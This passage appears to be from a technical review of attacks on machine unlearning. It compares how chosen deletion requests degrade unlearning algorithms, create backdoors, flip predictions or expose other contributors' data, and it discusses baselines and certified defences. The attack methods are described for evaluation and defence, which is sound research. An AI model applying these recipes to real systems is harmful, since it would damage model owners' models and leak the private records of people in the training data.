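In the backdoor test, guessing the wrong unlearning algorithm lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 17 percentage points. Keeping the algorithm secret would therefore help the owner somewhat, but the attack still worked on at least two thirds of triggered images. The Diabetes figures show that plans made for one algorithm also work against another, but they are too close to 100% to show much more.

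The backdoor rows come closer to a fair comparison of the algorithms than the main experiments do, because all three algorithms receive the same planned deletions in each row. Each algorithm was the most vulnerable of the three when the deletions were planned against it, so none is consistently the weakest, and the ranking depends on which algorithm the attacker expected.

The plans probably carry over because all three updates add up the loss gradients of the deleted records. The updates differ mainly in how they scale those gradients and at which parameters they compute them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* that, for language models that write out their reasoning, chosen deletions should work across unlearning methods that share an optimisation objective. Neither of the two image-and-survey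 studies tested whether a plan made for a gradient-based update also works against SISA or amnesiac unlearning, where the owner doesn't add the deleted records' gradients.

### A ranking that reversed with 25 images

Jasiorski and colleagues compared retraining, SISA, Fisher unlearning and influence unlearning, their name for the second-order update. In their most informative test, they removed just 25 training images, either from one class or, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the "worst 25 logits". A logit is a model's raw score for a class, so these were presumably the images the model handled worst. They didn't search for the most harmful deletions in any of their tests. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs for the two approximate methods, Fisher and influence unlearning. AFHQ is a set of animal photographs in three classes.

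| Images removed | Before | Retraining | Fisher | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 sevens | 99.02% | 98.87% | 84.28% | 90.89% |
| MNIST, worst 25 | 99.02% | 98.72% | 82.37% | 10.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 deer | 91.51% | 90.97% | 61.68% | 80.30% |
| AFHQ, 25 wild animals | 99.33% | 99.40% | 95.85% | 91.27% |

The two MNIST rows used the same settings for each algorithm, so the forget set is the main difference between them. When the owner removed 25 sevens, influence unlearning preserved more accuracy than Fisher unlearning. When the owner removed the worst 25 images, influence unlearning left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten digits, while accuracy after Fisher unlearning barely changed. Retraining lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points in either case, so nearly all the damage came from the approximate updates.

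The reversal makes sense given how the updates work. Influence unlearning adds up the deleted records' gradients, which tend to be large for images that the model fits poorly. The version of Fisher unlearning that Jasiorski and colleagues used on deep networks only adds noise, and which 25 images are deleted out of tens of thousands should hardly affect that noise. This makes Fisher unlearning harder for an attacker to manipulate, but the model's owner would still lose about 15 points of accuracy by using it.

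These results depend heavily on settings. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with random deletions of 5%, Jasiorski and colleagues lowered a cap on gradient size from 3 to 1 and kept the other listed settings the same. Accuracy after influence unlearning rose from 27.42% to 88.29%, a larger difference than any between algorithms in the two head-to-head studies. Fisher unlearning's results had a standard deviation of 28 points over the five CIFAR-10 runs in the table. If their code shares the sign error in their printed formula, influence unlearning strengthened the influence of the 25 images instead of removing it.

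The 25-image tests did not include SISA. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted 5% to 30% of the data at random, SISA's accuracy declined steadily, while full retraining lost almost no accuracy. They conclude that exact methods resist an attacker who deletes blindly, but that their experiments can't show how well these methods resist a better-informed attacker.

### Newer comparisons

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) addresses that question for retraining and compares retraining with two approximate methods, relabelling and SCRUB. Relabelling continues training with random labels on the deleted records. SCRUB trains the model to keep matching the original model's outputs in general, but not on the deleted records.

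They trained ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in nine rounds. Their strongest requester knew the whole training set and ranked the images by an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much a record improves accuracy on average when added to different subsets of the data. Under retraining, random deletions left accuracy at 83.2%. Deleting images in the order of a ranking fixed at the start left it at 81.6%, and updating the ranking during the deletions left it at 62.7%.

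The pattern under relabelling was broadly similar. With SCRUB, accuracy hardly fell, and the fixed ranking appeared not to reduce it after 9,000 deletions. So an approximate method withstood these requests better than exact retraining, whereas Jasiorski and colleagues found the opposite with Fisher and influence unlearning.

SCRUB's advantage is hard to interpret because the comparison measured accuracy, not how thoroughly each method had forgotten the records, so a method that ignored every request would have scored best. Both approximate methods also continue to train the model, and Cianfarani and Cohen attribute the rise in accuracy after each method's first round to this extra training. Their requester could delete 36% of the data, far more than the attackers in the backdoor experiments did.

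*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) adds a test of SISA in which the deletions depended on the records' labels. SISA started with higher accuracy than the paper's own method but lost more of it over a long run of such deletions. The paper's method has a theoretical guarantee for this case. Arazzi and colleagues ran their backdoor attack against five unlearning strategies, a wider range than Liu and colleagues covered, but they planted the trigger before training.

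Li and colleagues compared gradient ascent with NPO on language models in November 2026. In their attack, the owner unlearns some real-world entities, and this damages what the model knows about others. NPO did more damage in four of six settings and gradient ascent in the other two. The number of training passes mattered much more than the choice of method. In one test, the average loss of knowledge about the attacked entities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.066 after one pass to 0.855 after eight with gradient ascent, and from 0.087 to 0.784 with NPO.

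Those extra passes also made the model forget more of the data named in the request, raising the loss from 0.033 to 0.800 with gradient ascent. An owner can therefore make either method look safe by unlearning very little.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start each algorithm from the same trained model or, where SISA needs its own model, from models of equal accuracy. It would also give the attacker the same records, goal and number of deletions against each algorithm. The backdoor experiments let the number of deletions vary, which makes UnrollSGD look safer on CIFAR-10 than it might if the number were capped.

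Unlearning strength is harder to equalise, because the owner chooses τ, how to handle the Hessian and the number of passes, and each choice affects both how much damage the attack does and how much the model forgets. Experimenters could tune every algorithm until a common test finds equally little trace of the deleted records before launching the attack. Without that step, a comparison mostly favours the algorithm set to unlearn the least.

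A fair comparison also requires attacks that are equally well optimized against each algorithm. Experimenters could give each search for a forget set the same computing time, then run every forget set through every algorithm, as the transfer tests did for three algorithms. They should include full retraining, which would separate the harm caused by losing the records from the harm added by an approximate update. For SISA, they would also have to fix the number of shards and say whether the attacker knows which records share a shard.

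These comparisons would need many repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues list instability caused by non-convex losses among the weaknesses of existing attacks, and five or ten runs per algorithm are too few to rank algorithms whose results differ by a few points.

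## What random baselines show and what they leave out

A deletion attack both shrinks the training set and removes particular records from it. A random baseline deletes the same number of records, chosen at random. If the baseline does much less damage than the attack, the attacker's choice of records mattered. If it does as much, the choice made no difference, although the damage may still be a problem for the model's owner.

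Experimenters need a random baseline because deleting records can harm a model no matter who picks them. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that even a perfectly retrained model may perform worse simply because it had less data to learn from. In Cianfarani and Cohen's test with full retraining, deleting 9,000 of 25,000 images at random lowered the model's accuracy by more than four points. Deleting the images that a fixed ranking rated most valuable lowered it by only 1.6 points more. The ranking would look like a fairly strong attack if it were compared only with the original model, but most of the loss came from the number of images deleted.

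### Two designs

*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* uses the simpler design. The experimenters delete random records and check whether the model then assigns the test input to the attacker's target class. The attacker never alters the test input, so the baseline and the attack differ only in which records are deleted. With first-order unlearning on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 80% of the time and random deletion 8%, a gap that can be attributed to the choice of records.

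Liu and colleagues compare their backdoor without poisoning to a baseline that deletes the same number of records at random and also replaces the attack's trigger with a random one. When the attacker held a tenth of CIFAR-10, the baseline scored 1.8% and the attack 72.3%. The 70.5-point difference could come from the choice of records to delete, the trigger or both.

A score of 1.8% is close to what the model's ordinary mistakes would produce. After the random deletions, the model misclassified 10.7% of normal test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.2% of images from other classes would land in the target class. The same calculation for TinyImageNet, which has 100 classes, gives about 0.4%, and the baseline there scored 0.3%. The random trigger therefore did almost nothing, and any pattern the model responded to would have easily beaten this baseline.

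Liu and colleagues' attack with poisoning has a better baseline. The attacker fixes the trigger before training, so the chosen and the random deletions are tested with the same trigger.

### What an optimised trigger can do without unlearning

Hirano and Takemoto used a faint pattern, called a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, on unaltered networks. It serves the same purpose as the trigger in the backdoor attack but requires no unlearning.

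Hirano and Takemoto build the pattern from 10,000 training images. They start with a blank pattern and go through the images in random order. If the model does not yet classify an image with the current pattern added as the target class, they use the model's gradient to find a small change that moves the image toward that class. If the change succeeds, they add it to the pattern, then shrink the pattern if it exceeds the size limit. They make up to ten passes through the images and test the result on 10,000 others.

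Their two CIFAR-10 networks were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate, close to the 91.0% of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18. Success rose steeply as the pattern grew from 2% to 6% of the average image's size, and came close to 100% above 10%. The backdoor attack's limit is about 4.5% on this scale, within that steep rise. The success rate there could be well below the 80% they passed at 5% and still be large.

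Their success rate is slightly inflated because it counts images that already belonged to the target class. Without those, 80% would be about 78%. Random patterns of the same size did far worse. On ImageNet they succeeded less than 1% of the time, while optimised patterns at 6% of the average image's size succeeded roughly 30% to 75% of the time. A random trigger is therefore a poor substitute for an optimised one, regardless of what has been done to the model.

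Other work suggests that these results aren't specific to one method or class. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) found similar success for every target class in CIFAR-10, so birds, the class Liu and colleagues targeted, are probably not a special case. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), targeted patterns designed with CLIP, a public model that links images and text, succeeded 93% to 99% of the time against seven CIFAR-10 networks. Success depends heavily on how strong the pattern is allowed to be, so those rates show what is possible on CIFAR-10 but don't estimate what 6 steps would achieve.

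### The missing comparisons

A full test of the backdoor attack would cross the two kinds of trigger with three treatments of the data. Liu and colleagues' results fill two of the six cells:

| Trigger | No deletion | Random deletion | Chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 1.8% | – |
| Optimised | – | – | 72.3% |

Testing an optimised trigger with no deletion would show how much of the attack's success comes from an ordinary universal perturbation. Testing an optimised trigger after random deletion would show whether any deletion request of that size makes the model easier to fool. Testing a random trigger after chosen deletion would show whether the deletions bias the model toward the target class for patterns in general, though a random trigger would probably score low for the reason just given.

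The result for an optimised trigger after random deletion matters most. The published figures are compatible with a result of 50%, which would mean that choosing the records adds 22.3 percentage points, or 5%, which would mean that it adds 67.3.

The experimenters would have to optimise a separate trigger for each model, with the same size limit, images and computing time. A trigger tuned to the attacked model may do badly on the original model even if a different trigger would be equally effective there. Using one trigger for all three columns would therefore exaggerate the effect of the deletions.

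An attacker can also penalise any trigger that fools a clean model during the search, as Zhao and colleagues do for their planted backdoor. In the attack without poisoning, this would mean adding the original model's loss on triggered images with their true labels to the search objective. It would then be much harder to attribute a high success rate after deletion to the trigger alone.

Arazzi and colleagues come nearest to a crossed design, but their attack plants a trigger in the training data, and their "chosen" records are the ones they poison. On CIFAR-10 they measured the success rate before and after unlearning:

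| Trigger | Records to poison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 89.5% | 84.6% |
| Random | Chosen | 35.2% | 85.8% |
| Optimised | Random | 86.3% | 81.1% |

A random trigger does well here because the model trained on it, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors made from genuine data. It does show why the backdoor's success rate should also be measured before deletion. In the last row, the backdoor works 81.1% of the time after deletion, which would look like a successful unlearning attack if we didn't know that itworked 86.3% of the time before.

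### Net gain over random

Subtracting the random baseline's success rate from the attack's gives the gain from choosing the records. For the attack on single test inputs under SISA, that gain was 27 percentage points on the Diabetes data (74% against 47%) and 54 on CIFAR-10 (67% against 13%). The gain was twice as large on CIFAR-10, even though the attack succeeded more often on Diabetes.

If the published margins are standard errors, the attack's gain over random deletion is 27 ± 14 points on Diabetes, a little under two standard errors from zero, and 54 ± 9 points on CIFAR-10. Random deletion failed only 53% of the time on Diabetes, so the attack could gain at most 53 points there. It achieved about half of the possible gain on Diabetes and 62% on CIFAR-10, so the two results are closer by this measure than in raw points.

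Random deletion succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time against the other four algorithms on Diabetes. SISA may differ because it retrains the affected models, and randomness in that retraining can move a borderline input across the decision boundary regardless of which records were deleted. Retraining the same models with nothing deleted would test this. If the input still changed class nearly half the time, deletion would explain little of the 47% success rate against SISA.

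Random deletion can also work against the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' attack with poisoning, a trigger planted in 1% of the training images had these success rates under first-order unlearning:

| Attacker's share of the data | Before deletion | Random deletion | Chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.4% | 31.2% | 58.4% |
| 30% | 37.4% | 24.1% | 73.9% |
| 50% | 37.4% | 26.7% | 86.3% |

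The random deletions weakened the backdoor, perhaps because some of the deleted images carried the trigger. In the first row, deleting chosen records beat random deletion by 27.2 points, which measures the attacker's skill. The harm was smaller, because the owner's model became only 21.0 points worse than it had been before the deletions. If a paper reports only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other.

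Qian and colleagues report calibration error before deletion, after random deletion and after chosen deletion, so both calculations are possible for their misleading-confidence attack. On ImageNet-100, the attack raised the calibration error of the raw probabilities by 0.214, while random deletion raised it by 0.052, about a quarter as much. When isotonic regression corrected the probabilities, the error was 0.143 after random deletion and 0.190 after the attack, each with a margin of about 0.02. Given these margins, the net gain is too small to be confident of.

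### The average draw and the worst one

These baselines measure the average effect of random deletion, but an attacker who can simulate the owner's update can try many random forget sets in private and submit the most harmful one.

Random deletion succeeded 8% of the time against first-order unlearning on CIFAR-10. If every target were equally vulnerable and the draws were independent, at least one of 20 random sets would succeed 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the optimised attack. Simulating 20 first-order updates would take the attacker very little computation.

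The calculation may greatly overestimate random search. Perhaps 8% of the targets sit so close to a boundary that nearly any deletion moves them across it, and the rest never move under random deletion. More draws would then add nothing, and the optimised attack's advantage would be due to the optimisation. An average over targets can't show whether this is the case, but a count of successes for each target could.

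Optimised attacks with random restarts already make several tries, so a fair random baseline would use the same computing time and also keep its best set.

Some selection rules can do less harm than random deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen tested a rule that ranked images by their estimated value in a separate sample, as a contributor who couldn't see the rest of the training set might do. With retraining, this rule did less harm than random deletion, probably because the estimates were noisy. With relabelling, two rules that re-ranked the images after each round also appeared to do less harm. One ranked images by the model's loss, and the other by how easily an outsider could tell that they had been in the training set. If a selection rule does no more harm than random deletion, that is therefore weak evidence that no rule can do more.

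The same problem arises in privacy research. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that nearly all unlearning methods are tested on random records, and that this underestimates privacy leakage because it ignores how strongly the model memorised each record. A model owner who tests only random deletion requests could approve a method that fails on the requests most likely to cause trouble.

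### How many draws and seeds

The number of random sets needed depends on the claim. Five sets have only a 23% chance of including one from the most harmful 5%, and ten have a 40% chance. A 95% chance of including at least one set from the most harmful 1% requires 299 draws. If about 300 random sets all fail, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of random sets would succeed. Fewer draws are enough to show that the attacker's set is unusual. If it does more harm than all of 99 random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100.

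Testing many draws against one trained model gives little evidence about other models, because training involves chance. The experimenter also has to repeat the whole test with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Liu and colleagues measured each backdoor on about 7,200 triggered images, so the sampling error within one run is roughly half a percentage point. But all the images in a run share one model, one forget set and one trigger. The sample size for judging the attack's reliability is therefore five, the number of runs, and the published averages don't include a measure of how much the runs varied.

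Attacks on a single input need more repetition, because each attempt gives only a success or a failure. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten independent attempts and 5 with a hundred.

A sound test of an update that takes little compute might use ten trained models and 300 random sets for each, with the same models and target inputs for the attack and the baseline. It would report the average, the spread and the worst draw. This is practical when the update is a single formula, but full retraining would take 3,000 training runs, so most experimenters would have to use fewer draws and make a weaker claim. They should also say what their error bars represent. Over ten runs, a standard deviation is about three times as long as a standard error, so the same results can look noisy or precise depending on which one a paper reports.

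### Baselines in the papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers vary in what they compare their attacks with:

| Study | Main comparisons | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | No deletion; random deletion; an older attack aimed at labels | Margins given |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Before and after unlearning; random trigger; random choice of records to poison | Averages over several runs |
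| Chen and colleagues | Random deletion of the same size | Three evaluations, standard errors |
| Zhao and colleagues | Before and after unlearning; equal number of clean records deleted | Averages over three seeds |
| Cianfarani and Cohen | Random deletion; several simple selection rules | Four trials, one standard deviation |

Chen and colleagues, who attack language models, also test requests with harmful text appended. The baseline for these requests uses the same records with random text of the same length, so only the wording of the appended text differs. Chosen deletions destroyed almost all of one model's ability to generate the targeted answers, while random deletions of the same size destroyed about 38% of it. The experiments used 20 target examples, so each example changes a success rate by five percentage points.

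Zhao and colleagues used before-and-after readings, a clean-model penalty and matched deletions on an attack that plants data. Together, these would settle most of the doubt about the backdoor made by deletion alone if they were applied to it. None of the five studies tries to create a backdoor from genuine records, so the cells for Liu and colleagues' attack in the table remain empty.

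## How much deletion can change a fully retrained model

Retraining from scratch leaves no approximate update to exploit, so any remaining damage comes from losing the deleted records. An attack works against full retraining only if ordinary training on the retain set produces a model that does what the attacker wants. Delayed poisoning often meets this condition. In a selection attack, the whole retain set is genuine, so the attacker has to rely on how much the model depended on the deleted records.

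### A limit for strongly convex models

The limit that *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* proves for strongly convex losses has an exact form. If θ_D is the best fit to the full training data and θ_r the best fit to the retain set, then

‖θ_D − θ_r‖ ≤ 2L|D_u| / (MN).

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. |D_u| is the number of deleted records and N is the number of training records. L limits how steep the loss is, so moving the parameters by a distance d changes the loss on any record by at most Ld. M is the minimum curvature of the loss, so the loss rises by at least ½Md² at a distance d from its lowest point.

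The limit follows from comparing the average loss over all N records at θ_D and at θ_r, which are a distance d apart. The loss is at least ½Md² higher at θ_r. Since θ_r fits the retain set at least as well as θ_D does, the whole increase must come from the deleted records, each of which can add at most Ld/N. Therefore ½Md² ≤ |D_u|Ld/N, and dividing both sides by ½Md gives d ≤ 2L|D_u|/(MN).

With L = 1, M = 0.1 and N = 50,000, deleting 1,050 records (the number in the mildest CIFAR-10 backdoor attack) can move the parameters by at most 2 × 1,050 / (0.1 × 50,000) = 0.42. In a linear classifier whose inputs have length at most 1, no input's score can then change by more than 0.42. An input whose score is more than 0.42 from the decision boundary therefore keeps its class whichever 1,050 records the attacker picks, but a closer input might change class.

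Whether 0.42 is large depends on how far apart two models can be. A strongly convex loss keeps getting steeper away from its minimum, so a bound L on its steepness exists only if the parameters stay within a bounded region. With these values of L and M, that region can be at most 2L/M = 20 across. A distance of 0.42 is 2.1% of that maximum, the same as the percentage of records the attacker deletes.

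The limit is also fairly loose. In the five-number example, with θ kept between 0 and 10, L is 10 and M is 1, so the limit on how far deleting the 10 can move the average is 4. The actual change is 2. If M were 0.001 instead of 0.1 in the larger example, the limit would be 42, which is too large to be much use. Owners usually add curvature by penalizing large parameters. A stronger penalty reduces how much deletions can change the model, but it also makes the model fit the data less closely.

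None of this applies to neural networks, because their loss curves downward in places, so no positive M holds everywhere and the proof fails. The formula gives a distance of zero when nothing is deleted, but two networks trained on the same data from different seeds end up with different parameters.

### How few images can decide a prediction

For neural networks, researchers have to measure the effect of deletion by retraining. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how many training images they would need to remove before retrained networks misclassified a particular CIFAR-10 test image.

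Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training images, and more on subsets of other sizes. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training images were present. The formula gives every training image a weight, and the images with the largest positive weights raise the predicted margin most. To find how many of these images must be removed before the test image is misclassified, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained several networks each time, and estimated where the average margin reached zero. They added 20% to that number to be safe.

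The experiment covered 300 random test images. About half needed at most 250 training images removed, or 0.5% of the training set, to be misclassified (the paper's introduction puts the figure below 200). A fifth needed fewer than 40 removed. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300. The test used the average margin of several networks, so one unlucky training run can't explain the misclassifications.

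So targeted misclassification can work even when unlearning is perfect, at least if the attacker can delete any image in the training set. A real contributor can delete only their own images. If the 250 images that matter were spread evenly, someone who contributed a tenth of the data would hold about 25 of them and would have to make up the difference with less useful ones. The 300 test images may also include some that the network already got wrong, or nearly wrong, before anything was deleted.

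Planning such a request takes a lot of computation but is feasible at this scale. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 of the networks in a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week, and the same networks can be reused for every target. The attacker can then predict the result of full retraining by adding up weights. For removals of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, the predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96. For a large commercial model, the training runs would take too much computation to be feasible.

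The number of removals needed depended heavily on how the training images were ranked. With the best alternative ranking that Ilyas and colleagues tried, it took over 600 removals per test image, instead of 40, to get the most fragile fifth of the test images misclassified. The alternatives included influence scores, the kind of ranking an attacker would use against second-order unlearning.

Deletion is still weaker than poisoning. When Ilyas and colleagues mislabelled training images instead of removing them, 35 were enough to flip the model's predictions for half of the test images.

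Text classifiers vary more in how easily deletions change their predictions. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes a search for training examples whose removal flips a given prediction. It found such a set for about 80% of movie reviews but only about 10% of essays. Many of these sets contained only tens of examples, and in one case a single example was enough. The model had been confident about some of the flipped predictions, so confidence is a poor guide to how well a prediction will withstand deletions.

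### Why more data may not help

Statisticians have found the same fragility in much simpler models. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) looked for small groups of observations whose removal would change the conclusions of published economics papers. They ranked the observations by influence, removed the top ones, and ran the analysis again. The largest change that removing that many observations can cause is at least as large as the change they found in the second run.

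Removing less than 1% of the sample reversed several results. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results did not reverse even with 5% or 10% of the sample removed.

The largest change from removing a given share of the data is approximately σ × T, where σ measures how noisy the estimate is before accounting for sample size, and T depends mostly on the share removed. If the scores follow a bell curve and the share is 1%, T is 0.0266, so 0.0266σ is about the largest estimate that removing 1% of the data can reduce to zero. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.01σ and this estimate is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call significant. With a million observations, the same estimate is 27 standard errors from zero, but removing 1% of the data can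 still reduce it to zero.

Broderick and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity doesn't vanish as the sample grows, and that it can occur when the model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers. This assumes that the share deleted stays fixed, which at one per cent means deleting 10,000 records from a million. A large dataset therefore protects its owner against a contributor with a fixed number of records, but not against one who holds a fixed share of the data. By the same formula, deleting 100 records gives a change of 0.0266σ in a sample of 10,000 but about 0.0004σ in a sample of a million.

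### Genuine records, with and without retraining

The experiments above removed records to flip one prediction or one estimate. *Unlearn and Burn*, which mostly concerns requests with altered images, also tests how much unlearning genuine records can reduce a model's general accuracy. In this test, the owner finds the stored training images that most closely match the requester's uploads and unlearns those instead, so the requester can only choose which genuine images the owner removes.

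The experimenters drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from CIFAR-10 and applied gradient ascent. They measured the retain error, the share of the retain set that the updated model misclassifies:

| Images in the forget set | Worst set | Average set | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

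Requests with ten well-chosen images did far more harm than requests with a hundred. The owner processed images in batches of 128, so every request in the table led to a single step. If that step followed the average gradient of the batch, as is usual, one badly fitted image would have a weight of one tenth in a set of ten but only one hundredth in a set of a hundred. By contrast, the first-order update described earlier adds the gradients, so a larger request makes a larger step.

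With exact unlearning, by contrast, the worst retain error across 500 random deletion sets of each size was 12.8% for 100 images, 13.9% for 500, 13.7% for 1,000 and 13.9% for 5,000. The average stayed between 11.2% and 11.4%, so the worst set was about 1.5 percentage points above average at 100 images and about 2.5 points above at 5,000. *Unlearn and Burn* attributes the slight increase to training on fewer images, although nearly all of it came between 100 and 500 deletions.

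Even these small gaps may overstate the effect of choosing which data to delete, because each forget set required a new training run with its own random variation. The worst of 500 draws from a bell curve is typically three standard deviations above the average, so if retraining on identical data gave errors with a standard deviation of half a point, that alone would produce a gap of 1.5 points. Retraining 500 times with the same forget set would show how much of the gap comes from this variation. The retrained networks apparently fitted their training data less closely than the model used for gradient ascent, so their higher average error isn't evidence that exact unlearning is worse.

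A random search is also a weak attack. Cianfarani and Cohen's best-informed requester did far more damage to a retrained model than random deletion did, but deleted 36% of the data. Together, the two experiments suggest that a small request can't change a retrained model's general accuracy much. The *Datamodels* experiment shows that a small request can still change the model's answer for a particular input. It remains unknown whether a backdoor made only by deletion would survive retraining.

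### Differential privacy over groups of records

An owner can limit the influence of any record in advance by training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record makes much difference to the result. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible models,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

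Differential privacy is a privacy guarantee, but it also limits other effects of deletion because O can be any set of models, such as all those that misclassify a given input or have a working trigger. Let X′ be the full dataset, X the dataset after one deletion, and δ zero. The deletion can then multiply the probability of getting a model in O by at most e^ε. For k deletions, the factor is at most e^(kε), because the inequality applies once for each deleted record.

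The main weakness of this bound is that it grows exponentially with the number of deletions. Suppose ε is 0.1 and training on the full data misclassifies a certain input 1% of the time. After ten deletions, the probability is at most 2.7%. After 47, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. To keep the limit at 2.7% for 1,050 deletions, the owner would need an ε of about 0.001, which would probably take enough noise to ruin the model.

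If ε were small enough to cover everyone who might ask for deletion, the owner wouldn't need to unlearn at all. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the owner publishes one differentially private result and ignores all deletion requests, so an attacker has no update to exploit.

Guo and colleagues' certified removal guarantee doesn't keep the retrained model close to the original, so it offers no protection against an attack that succeeds through retraining itself.

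### Counting votes across shards

Sharded training can give a guarantee without noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains one model per shard and takes a vote, as in SISA, but assigns each record to one of the k shards by a fixed hash of the record's contents. Adding or removing one record therefore never moves another to a different shard.

A deletion changes one shard and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives this as a share of all k votes, so the gap shrinks by at most 2/k. The prediction is safe as long as the number of changed shards is less than half the gap in votes.

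Suppose five models vote 5 to 0 for "bird". If an attacker changes one shard, the vote is at worst 4 to 1. If the attacker changes two, it is at worst 3 to 2, so "bird" still wins. Changing three could make it lose 2 to 3. If the 1,050 deletions of the backdoor attack were scattered over five equal shards, each would lose about 210 images. All five models would change, so the guarantee would no longer apply, even to a unanimous vote. The models might well still vote as before, since each would have lost only 2.1% of its data.

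If all 1,050 deletions fell in two shards, the unanimous vote would be safe. An owner could use this by keeping each contributor's records in a single shard, so that one person could change only one vote. Someone with several accounts could still change more than one.

With more shards, more votes can change without changing the prediction, but accuracy falls. Levine and Feizi used this method to guarantee that the predictions for at least half of the test images would not change after over 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, 20 on a set of German traffic signs, and only nine on CIFAR-10. In the *Datamodels* experiment, about 250 removals flipped the predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 images. That experiment used different models, so the true limit for a sharded CIFAR-10 model needn't lie between nine and 250.

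Levine and Feizi have to make training deterministic, with fixed seeds and a fixed order of records, because they compare two separately trained ensembles. SISA with majority voting doesn't need this, because a deletion leaves the other shards' models unchanged, so their votes can't change. The guarantee covers only requests that affect few enough shards, so the attacks that succeeded against SISA don't contradict it.

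A much better guarantee of this kind may not exist. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), shard voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and each shard's model learns from its data as efficiently as possible, though that factor can be large in practice. The conjecture also concerns attackers who can poison the data, so a better guarantee might be possible against deletions alone.

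### Requests that depend on the published model

So far we have assumed that the owner's unlearning is exact. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that SISA can lose this exactness when people choose their deletions after seeing the model. People can do this without meaning any harm. For example, if researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, those people are likely to ask for deletion.

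Suppose SISA splits 40 cat photographs at random between two shards, 20 in each, and the service publishes both models' predictions. A requester uses those predictions to work out which photographs trained the first model, and has those 20 deleted. The owner retrains the first model correctly, but all 20 remaining cat photographs are now in the second shard. A new random split would have only about a one in a million chance of putting them all there, so the result no longer has the distribution of a fully retrained model. The first model also has no cats to learn from, so the requester has in effect removed one vote for "cat".

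Gupta and colleagues built practical attacks on this principle against two versions of SISA, using the image datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The deletions produced models clearly distinguishable from retrained ones. Some methods, including certified removal and full retraining with a new seed, are immune because they use no randomness or draw their random numbers after the deletion request arrives.

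"Adaptive Machine Unlearning" proposes that a model owner using SISA publish only predictions that are differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training, such as which record went to which shard. The owner can do this by adding noise when combining the shard models' votes. The paper proves that, under this kind of privacy, any unlearning method with a guarantee against deletion requests fixed in advance also has a slightly weaker guarantee against requests chosen in response to the model. In its experiments, less noise than the proof requires was enough to stop the attacks.

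A deleted record can still leave traces. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) constructs an algorithm that meets Gupta and colleagues' definition but reveals deleted records in what it publishes afterwards. The deletion requests themselves can also carry information about a deleted record. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, someone reads Alice's message on a public board and has her record deleted, then has Bob's deleted if the message mentions Bob, or Charlie's if it doesn't. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from who is missing whether Alice mentioned Bob, even though her message is gone.

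### Deletions that expose other people's records

Perfect retraining can also reveal records that nobody asked to delete. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median. Suppose five people contribute the numbers 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the owner publishes the median, 5. Alice, who contributed the 9, asks the owner to delete it. Four numbers remain, and if the owner takes the lower of the middle two, the new median is 3. Alice now knows another person's number, which she couldn't have learned without deleting her own.

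An exact median reveals someone's number even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that an owner can perform once with differential privacy, but in which deletions expose almost the whole dataset. The data consist of n/2 ordinary records and some special records that belong to the attacker. The task is to answer a batch of questions about how many ordinary records fall into certain groups, and the number of special records determines which batch. One batch of approximate answers reveals little, but each time the attacker deletes enough special records, perfect retraining produces answers to the next batch. Once the attacker has every batch, they can reconstruct nearly all the ordinary records unless the answers are off by around √n or more. The number of special records needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

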